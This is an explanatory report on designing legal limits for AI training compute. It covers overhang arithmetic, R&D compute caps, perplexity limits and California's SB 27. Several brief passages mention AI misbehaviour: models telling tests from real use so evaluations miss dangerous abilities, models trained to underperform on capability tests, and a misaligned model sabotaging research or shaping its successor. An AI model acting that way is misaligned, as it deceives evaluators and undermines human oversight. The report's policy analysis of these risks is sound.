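# Designing limits on AI training compute: fixed ceilings, rising ceilings and audited training runs

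## What a compute limit is and why its ending matters

A compute limit is a legal maximum on the computing power that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Supporters propose such limits to slow work on the most capable systems and give safety researchers and public institutions time to prepare. The proposals differ in where they set the maximum, whether it rises over time and what ends it. The ending deserves more attention than it usually gets, because chip makers and researchers keep working while a limit is in force. If the limit then ends suddenly, developers may be able to train a model far beyond anything it allowed, without anyone having seen the models in between.

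### How developers train a model, and what FLOP measure

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run huge quantities of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

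A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips gives the training compute of a week-long run.

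Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute of any notable model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. 100,000 A100s running at full speed would take roughly fifty weeks to do that much computation (newer chips are faster). Like many such figures, this is an estimate. When developers publish no number, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* estimates one from evidence such as the hardware used and how long it ran. About half of the notable models have no figure at all.

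### Why more compute has meant more capable models

The compute behind frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in total, by the count in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such figures. Developers have paid for this because the returns were predictable. Researchers measure a language model's basic performance by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word, and they have found that loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, roughly a power law:

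loss ≈ a × (compute)^−b

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. In this simplified form, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so a developer can forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones. These regularities are called scaling laws.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a model's ability at a particular task can appear suddenly, even when its loss falls smoothly. So a regulator who knows the size of a planned training run knows roughly how well the model will predict text, but much less about whether it will be able to break into a computer network.

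AI models also improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let the same compute produce a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. As an example, it notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Researchers combine growth in compute and efficiency in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. A run that uses twice the compute, with methods three times as efficient, has six times the effective compute. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency grew two- to sixfold, effective compute would grow ten- to thirtyfold a year.

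The two drivers can diverge widely. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Commenters there suspect that the strongest Claude models used more. Even so, a developer near the front of the field has used about a tenth of the Astra estimate for much of its model range, and a ceiling in FLOP would not limit improvement that doesn't come from more compute.

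### Why regulators reach for compute

Despite these weaknesses, FLOP are worth counting, mostly because the alternatives are harder to count or control. Once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can easily copy it; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, and failed. Chips are physical objects, so two developers cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and its owner can shut a user out. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need industrial buildings and tens of megawatts of power, and a small number of companies dominate key steps in making the most advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases its case for regulating compute on these properties. Analysts can also track chips across borders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's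 AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Just as important, a regulator can test what a model can do only once it exists, but a developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run beforehand from the network's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that developers do this anyway, since nobody commits tens of thousands of chips without a budget. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the code or the data.

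Governments have already used the measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and places extra duties on their providers. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. These are thresholds above which a developer has to report or test. A ceiling is stricter, because a developer may not train above it at all. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but would be uneasy with a ceiling alone. Compute is imperfectly related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, so they recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models worth examining, and generally choosing safeguards based on what the examination finds.

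### What a limit could buy, and what it costs

People who want to limit training compute do so to gain time. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), is the most direct recent statement of what that time is for. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of that day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if they used it to work on alignment (getting systems to pursue what their developers intend). The extra time would also let the public debate how society should use the technology.

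Limiting compute also has drawbacks. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is anywhere near right, people will die because of each year's delay. A company that slows down could also lose its lead. Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Internationally, the worry is that a US slowdown would let China take the lead. A slowdown could also put a lot of money at risk, because about 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

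How to weigh these against each other depends a lot on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei wants to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international deal.

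A developer that slows down alone bears the disadvantage alone, which is why some people inside the companies are now pressing for common rules. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for it. They did not ask for a pause, as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, is quoted as saying in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

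The statement proposes no mechanism and does not mention a cap on compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as control over when developers in a given country, or everywhere, reach a specified level of capability. A compute limit is one possible tool for this. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and he particularly objects to halting progress and then resuming it later in a worse position.

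### Overhang

The worse position many critics of a pause have in mind is an overhang, a gap between the largest training run developers could do and the largest they are allowed to do. Suppose a law caps every run at the size of today's largest for two years, while chip factories keep producing and developers keep building data centres. If the largest run developers could do keeps growing at the recent rate of fivefold a year, it will be 5 times the cap after one year and 25 times after two. The overhang is then 25-fold, or about 1.4 factors of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 25).

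On the day the cap ends, a developer could start a training run 25 times as large as any before it. Without the cap, developers might have reached that size by the same date, but someone would first have trained a model with 5 times the compute the cap allowed, and researchers and users would have had perhaps a year to find its flaws.

The example is deliberately simplified. The ability to carry out bigger training runs might well grow more slowly under a cap, since part of its past growth came from rising investment, and investors may pay less for chips that nobody is allowed to use for a bigger run. Developers can apply most new algorithmic methods under the cap straight away, so capped models keep improving and those gains are not held back until the cap ends. The exceptions are methods that work only, or work best, at larger scale, whose gains would all arrive with the first big run.

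### When a jump follows, and when it does not

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote *Cruxes for overhang* in 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. His central claim is that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if the limit is suddenly reversed or evaded *and* progress can largely "catch back up to where it would have been".

The jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can then catch up. If a limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, even an enormous overhang is harmless, because no developer ever gets to use it. If the limit loosens gradually, developers work through the gap over years. If the limit ends overnight but developers cannot catch up, perhaps because doing a 25-unit run well requires experience with a 5-unit run, progress resumes from about where it stopped, and the time gained was a true delay. Stein-Perlman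 expected the outcome to be somewhere between full recovery and none, but said he did not know where. The post has no data on the question, and he doubted that good historical parallels exist, so its value lies in showing what one would have to find out.

Beyond the general unease about speed, he also had a reason for thinking a jump harmful in itself. Time for preparation is most useful in the critical window, the range of capabilities just below the dangerous ones, when researchers have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the dangers they face. Amodei made the same point from the opposite direction in his remark about bacteria. A cap that comes early, holds for two years and then releases a jump straight through the window would trade time in the window for less useful time before it.

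The objection does not apply to every way of slowing AI. Stein-Perlman called that general version "far too strong", since some methods, such as making compute more expensive, do not leave developers with capacity that they are forbidden to use now but could use once a limit ends. The objection applies mainly to caps on training compute, and how strongly it applies depends on the cap's design.

### Three designs

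A fixed ceiling stays at one level until a date or a condition ends it. It is the easiest design to write down and check, because an inspector needs to know only the size of the training run and doesn't have to judge the model. The March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 proposed a limit of this kind. The overhang can grow for as long as the ceiling lasts, so the danger is greatest on the day it ends. That day may come earlier than planned if a court strikes down the law or a foreign advance frightens legislators into repealing it.

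With a rising ceiling, the permitted size of models goes up over time, by a schedule or by decision. Suppose the ceiling starts at 1 unit and triples every year, while the size developers are able to train grows fivefold. After two years they may train models of 9 units and could train models of 25. The overhang is less than threefold, compared with 25-fold under a fixed ceiling, and the world has had models of intermediate size to learn from. However, a rising ceiling delays development less than a fixed one throughout. If it rises as fast as developers' ability, it slows nothing, and if it rises more slowly, some overhang still builds up. Someone also has to choose the rate, possibly years ahead, without knowing at what size dangerous capabilities begin.

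Mandatory audits require an outside examiner to inspect any training run above a certain size, called the audit threshold. The examiner relies mainly on safety evaluations, which test whether the model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. A developer that passes may train as large a model as it can afford, so the rule creates no overhang for that developer. One that fails is in effect under a ceiling until it fixes the problem. Stein-Perlman preferred audits of this kind, or perhaps a gradually rising ceiling, to a temporary ceiling. Of the three designs, audits are also the closest to what Heim and Koessler recommend. But audits depend on reliable tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which could cause tests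 to miss dangerous abilities. Audits also don't guarantee any particular delay. If every model passes, they slow development only for as long as testing takes.

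## Choosing what the limit counts

Fixed ceilings, rising ceilings and audit thresholds all need a quantity to measure. The examples so far have used the FLOP in a single training run. A designer could instead limit a company's yearly computing for research and development (R&D), the share of its computing that goes to R&D, or the measured ability of its models. The choice matters because developers will shift their effort to whatever the law doesn't count.

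| Quantity limited | What it slows | What it leaves out | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one training run | Gains from larger models | Better methods, and computing outside the run | Records of one large job, compared with the chips and time it took |
| A company's yearly R&D compute | Experiments as well as large runs | Published research and work at other companies | Logs of all the company's computing, sorted by purpose |
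| Share of compute spent on R&D | The same, in proportion to the company's size | Growth in the company's total computing | The same logs, plus evidence that outside customers are genuine |
| Measured capability | Progress from any source that the test picks up | Abilities that the test doesn't cover or that a model hides | Tests on the trained model |

### Why a cap on single runs catches less than it did

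In 2023 most of a language model's ability came from pre-training, so the amount of computing used in pre-training indicated that ability fairly well. Post-training now includes a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm reinforces the successful attempts. A law that counts only pre-training misses this stage. If drafters include it, they must also decide whether to count the computing used to produce the attempts, which is substantial but doesn't change the model's weights.

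A model can also do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer. It may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose among them. This computing happens each time someone uses the model, so none of it appears in the training total. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ widely in what they get done.

Training data can also hide computing. Developers train on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote for the purpose, and generating and filtering it can take more compute than the training run that follows. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model gains some of the stronger model's ability with less compute. Lifland and colleagues believe that much of China's progress comes from distilling leading US models and using algorithms discovered in the US. A developer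 under the cap could similarly distill a model that the cap doesn't cover, such as one trained abroad or before the law took effect.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) gives one rough measurement of how much all this matters. It examines how fast models whose weights anyone can download improved when the quality of the underlying pre-trained model stayed the same. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, still rose 52% as fast as the trend for the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds generally, a limit that froze pre-training quality would at most about halve the speed of progress.

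Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into the later stages. A ceiling measured in FLOP would be even looser, because it doesn't limit improvements in pre-training methods.

### Capping a company's research computing

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that the final training run uses only about 10% of a company's R&D compute. Experiments, data generation and failed runs draw on the rest. The evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from one estimate for one developer in one year, with some support from the financial disclosures of smaller Chinese companies, and Calero says that the ratio could change. But even if final runs took a third of R&D compute, a cap on them would leave two-thirds unrestricted.

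Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D compute a year and uses 10 on its final run. A regulator halves the permitted run to 5 units. The company now has 95 units for everything else instead of 90, and most algorithmic progress comes from that work. The cap has made the company's next model smaller and its research on methods slightly faster. (There is an effect in the other direction, since some methods show their worth only in large models. Calero's example is reasoning, which he thinks would not have worked in a model the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, however many experiments its developers had run.)

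Calero therefore proposes combining three restrictions. A hard cap would limit the total compute each company may use for R&D in a year. Below that cap, a progressive tax would make each additional unit of compute more expensive, starting at a threshold high enough that small companies pay nothing. A separate cap on single runs would serve as a backstop, since the company in the example could otherwise stop its experiments and train a model ten times its usual size with the same yearly allowance. The cap on single runs would also limit models immediately, whereas slowing research takes time to result in weaker models.

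He uses both a cap and a tax because he expects different harms to grow in different ways. If crossing some level of capability could bring sudden catastrophe, the regulator wants certainty about the quantity of compute, which a cap provides. If harm grows smoothly, as with disruption that society needs time to absorb, a tax limits it at lower cost because the most valuable work can continue. Companies will pay more for compute as AI becomes more useful, so a tax also releases some of the overhang gradually, and a tax at a constant rate slows development less each year.

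A limit on all R&D compute is much harder to inspect than a limit on a single training run, because R&D consists of thousands of small jobs and a company could label some of them as service to customers. Calero suggests using the detailed records that companies already keep, and checking them by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the company's total. In doubtful cases, he would count any computing that the company controls and whose outputs benefit its R&D, including computing it buys from others. The law would also have to add together the compute of related companies, or a developer could get a second allowance by splitting in two.

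Two of his caveats about the cap's effect would apply even if records were perfect. A cap on each company restrains only the leaders, so others catch up and more companies get close to the front. Published research from other companies and universities would also keep improving everyone's methods. He thinks this might also require a cap on the whole field.

### Limiting the share spent on research

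A regulator who writes an R&D cap in FLOP has to revise the number as chips improve. Limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to R&D avoids this. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed requiring each frontier company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including all training, experiments and AI agents that do research. Raising the minimum for serving customers to 100% would amount to a pause.

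To check the 70%, auditors with about the same access as employees would confirm that the customers are real. A company could still get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the proposal also forbids companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their models produce for customers.

To enforce the safety minimum, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would struggle to check the research directly because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, and much work is both. Under the publication rule, a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of it but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies may keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid publishing them, which would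 make the research less relevant to real models. The proposal would start the minimum at around 5% and raise it once the publication rules seem to work.

A fixed share lets R&D compute grow with the company. If a developer triples its computing in a year, the R&D compute allowed under a 5% share triples too. The company can also return the chips in the 70% to research when the rule ends, so a share limit builds an overhang, as a ceiling on run size does.

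As an alternative to the minimum for customers, the same proposal includes a rule that AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule doesn't limit the size of training runs. It is meant to slow a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one and the rule barely slows research, but if they improve very quickly, the older model is far behind and the rule slows research a lot. People who doubt that the loop will ever run fast should therefore expect the rule to do little harm.

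In the group's modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high levels. The group prefers that pattern because it thinks extra time is most valuable when models are highly capable. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor. Enforcing it would be harder than measuring a run, because an auditor would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research.

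Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has proposed a simpler version in which companies would have to release a model to the public before using it in their own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears this would create perverse incentives. A company in a hurry to use a new model internally would have a reason to release it before finishing its safety work.

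### Capping capability itself

All of these quantities are stand-ins for what models can do, so some proposals would limit that directly. The one with most support inside the companies uses pre-training loss, which people often express as perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity is better.

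In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity to set shared safety standards. They would agree on a perplexity limit and keep their models above it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan, responded in December by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

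Perplexity has a great advantage over FLOP because it falls when pre-training methods improve, even if compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who makes this point. The METR member doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration. Scaling laws also let a developer predict the loss of a large run, so a limit could still apply before the run starts.

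Comparing models from different companies is harder. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which may be single characters or whole words. O’Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the figure depends on how a developer splits the text, on the vocabulary and on the choice of test documents. An inspector can fix some of this by testing every model on the same documents and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

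Cheating is a harder problem to solve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other proposals, and could be one part of a larger set of rules.

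The other weakness, which Ivanov tried to measure, is that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes. A broad index of test scores would include the gains from that stage. But nobody can compute the index until the model exists, and a developer could train a model to underperform on the tests.

Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. Their main proposal uses such an index to decide when to tighten or loosen the compute minimums. That seems a better use of the index, because a wrong score would then lead to a badly set limit, which the regulator can correct, rather than no limit at all.

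### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, with the support of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It combines a cap on the share of compute with a waiting period for new models, and both would take effect on April 1, 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two measures would work.

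The bill covers "very large" frontier developers, defined as companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past twelve months, including compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These companies could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier R&D, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage.

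The waiting period, whose length is also blank, would begin when a developer last changed the weights of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. During this period, the developer could train and test the model, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's outputs to materially improve how it builds and trains frontier models.

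From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. White explains in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that companies would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their compute.

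Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They think, quite optimistically, that it could gain a year. But they have two serious worries. The first is that the bill exempts models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Methods are probably improving so fast that a new model just under this threshold can outperform the older, larger models that the bill would permit after a wait of several months. A company could therefore automate its research with small new models, and the rule would barely affect it. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. The second worry is that the limits will be too weak and arrive too late, since members of the group expect AI systems to surpass human AI researchers during 2027.

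Enforcement looks weak at the start. Independent verification of the monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies until then. Fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. A large developer could also let start-ups do research with its newest models and benefit from the results, because the bill doesn't count that work against the developer's cap.

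Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but says he would not have a year earlier, when he would have worried more about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He also reports that the commentator Roon likes other provisions but is uneasy about a cap on the share of compute. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, that would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years.

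### Rules for counting operations

Whichever quantity a law limits, if the unit is FLOP then someone must write down how to count them. For a standard network, engineers use a simple approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Generating text requires only the prediction, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

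The formula doesn't determine where a run begins and ends. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stops, and later spends 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. If these count as separate runs, both are legal, but if they count as one, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the developer has broken the law. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's existing frontier AI statute takes the stricter approach, adding compute from later fine-tuning and modifications to that of the original training when comparing a model with its threshold of 10²⁶.

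A cumulative rule stops a developer from exceeding a ceiling through a series of training runs that are each below the limit. A small company that adjusts someone else's large model also inherits nearly all of that model's compute total, so the law has to specify who is responsible for it. The same rule should cover a developer that trains several models separately and then merges them.

A similar question is whether the limit should also count the compute used to generate training data. If a second model of the same size generated all 10 trillion tokens in the example above, that took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used for training. If the developer generated ten versions of every passage and kept the best, the figure rises to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the training compute, so a count that excludes it could miss most of the compute used to produce the model.

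It is less clear whether to count the compute used to train a model that wrote some of the training data. Counting it would stop developers from using distillation to get around the limit. But AI-written text is now all over the web, so a strict rule would add other models' training compute to the total for almost every new model, even if its developer never chose to use their output. A reasonable compromise is to count that compute only when the developer generated or bought the text on purpose.

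The count also depends on number formats. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8 or 4, and they work faster with shorter ones. The Nvidia A100 can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, twice its rate for 16-bit numbers. Integer operations aren't floating-point operations, so a law that limits only floating-point operations would encourage developers to train with integers. If the law counts every operation equally, a developer that uses 8-bit numbers reaches the ceiling in half the time on the same chip. If it counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, the count follows the use of chips more closely. But a developer that learns to train well with 8-bit numbers then gets twice as many operations under the same ceiling. That doubling equals about five months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

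If a limit caps the share of compute used for R&D, the way operations are weighted can change a company's measured share even when its work stays the same. For example, a company might use half its A100s for research in 16-bit numbers and half to serve customers in 8-bit numbers. If every operation counts equally, research makes up a third of the total, although it occupies half the chips. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could choose the method and assign its chips to make its R&D share look as small as possible, and that companies with a wider mix of chips could do this more easily. Writing a single weighting into the law would stop developers from choosing the method, though they could still decide which chips do which work.

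## Estimating the jump when a limit is lifted

Once a law defines what it counts, a designer can estimate how far developers might jump when the law ends. For a ceiling on single training runs, the estimate needs F, the size of the largest run a developer could do, and C, the size of the largest run the law allows.

overhang = log₁₀(F / C)

An overhang of 1 means developers could train a model with ten times the permitted compute, and an overhang of 2 means a hundred times.

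### The basic calculation

If F grows g-fold a year and C stays fixed, the overhang grows by log₁₀(g) a year:

overhang after t years = log₁₀(F₀ / C) + t × log₁₀(g)

F₀ is the largest possible run on the day the ceiling takes effect. If legislators set the ceiling at exactly that size, the first term is zero. If g is also 5, the overhang grows by about 0.7 a year. Developers could do a run 2.2 times the permitted size after six months, 25 times after two years, and 3,125 times after five years.

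A small error in g changes the estimated jump far more over five years than over six months. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth in the training compute of frontier language models. At those rates, the estimated jump is 2.0 to 2.4 times over six months and 1,024 to 7,776 times over five years.

The size of the jump also depends on where the ceiling starts. If legislators set C at ten times the largest run possible today, F needs about 17 months to reach it. A two-year ceiling at this level would restrain developers only for its last seven months, and F would be 2.5 times C when it ended.

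Legislators are more likely to make the opposite mistake, setting C at the size of the largest run so far and assuming that the overhang starts at zero. Developers rarely use all their chips for one run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis and the largest known, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the site could carry out about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A ceiling at Astra's size would therefore start with an overhang of about 0.6, at least for a developer that could use the whole site for one run.

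### How fast the largest possible run grows

The fivefold rate describes what developers chose to do while their budgets were rising quickly. Most of the growth has come from spending. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the cost of a frontier training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these rates is 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute, though the fit is rough because the figures cover different years.

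The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly than training runs, at about 2.5-fold a year. These rates lead to very different overhangs under a fixed ceiling:

| What F follows | Growth per year | After six months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recent trend in training compute | 5× | 2.2× | 25× | 3,125× |
| The computing power of new chips sold | 2.5× | 1.6× | 6.3× | 98× |
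| Better chips on a constant budget | 1.49× | 1.2× | 2.2× | 7.3× |

Plans for the largest sites fall between the first two rows. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027. This is growth of roughly 3.4-fold a year.

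For a ceiling that lasts a year or two, the higher rates are plausible. A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as the developer keeps taking a larger share of them. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and others still hold a large part of the world's AI compute. But Epoch AI notes that the top companies may hold a much bigger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

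Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth may also be running out. At some point, a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods than to plan a longer run. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Extending the fivefold rate over five years therefore needs a good reason. If F grew fivefold a year for two years and then 2.5-fold a year for three, the gap after five years would be about 390-fold, which is still enormous but an eighth of the figure from the simple formula.

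If a ceiling began now and ended in about a year, one could estimate the jump from construction plans instead of growth rates. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. On the same assumptions as before, the site could carry out nearly 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about ten times the Astra estimate. Colossus 2 could already carry out about four times the Astra estimate in the same period.

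### What better methods add

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Anson Ho reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top score on any one test, so researchers have only a handful of models to fit trends to.

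Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute and concludes that the compute required halves every two months. That figure measures how fast others can match what the leaders have already done, which may be much easier than advancing the frontier.

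Gundlach's figure comes closest to describing a developer under a ceiling, since a limit on FLOP restricts the product of model size and data. But it is probably still too low, because the developer could replace poor data with better data, and Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from that.

How much of this progress adds to the jump depends on what the law limits. Suppose methods improve tenfold a year and F grows fivefold, and a ceiling holds for two years. Under a ceiling in FLOP, developers use the better methods immediately, so their models gain a hundredfold in effective compute while the ceiling is in force. They can't use the 25-fold increase in size until it ends. Under a ceiling on capability, they can't use either gain, so the whole 2,500-fold increase in effective compute would become available when the limit ended. That is an overhang of 3.4 instead of 1.4. This is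 a serious disadvantage of capping capability directly at a fixed level, and it arises because such a cap slows progress from every source.

Even under a ceiling in FLOP, some gains from better methods may have to wait until it is lifted, because many methods work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes of this kind. One was the move to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, from an older design called the LSTM. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

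Capped models therefore improve more slowly than the historical trend suggests, since part of that trend came from using the same few inventions at ever larger scale. But an invention made under the ceiling could be worth more once the ceiling ends. In the comparison above, a 30-fold increase in compute raised the transformer's advantage about fourfold. If researchers found a method whose advantage grew with compute in the same way during a two-year ceiling, the 25-fold jump in size would raise its advantage by a further factor of 3.8, making the effective jump about 95-fold.

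The transformer may be the most important invention in the field, so this is close to a worst case. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the 88% figure extrapolates their results to runs a hundred thousand times as large.

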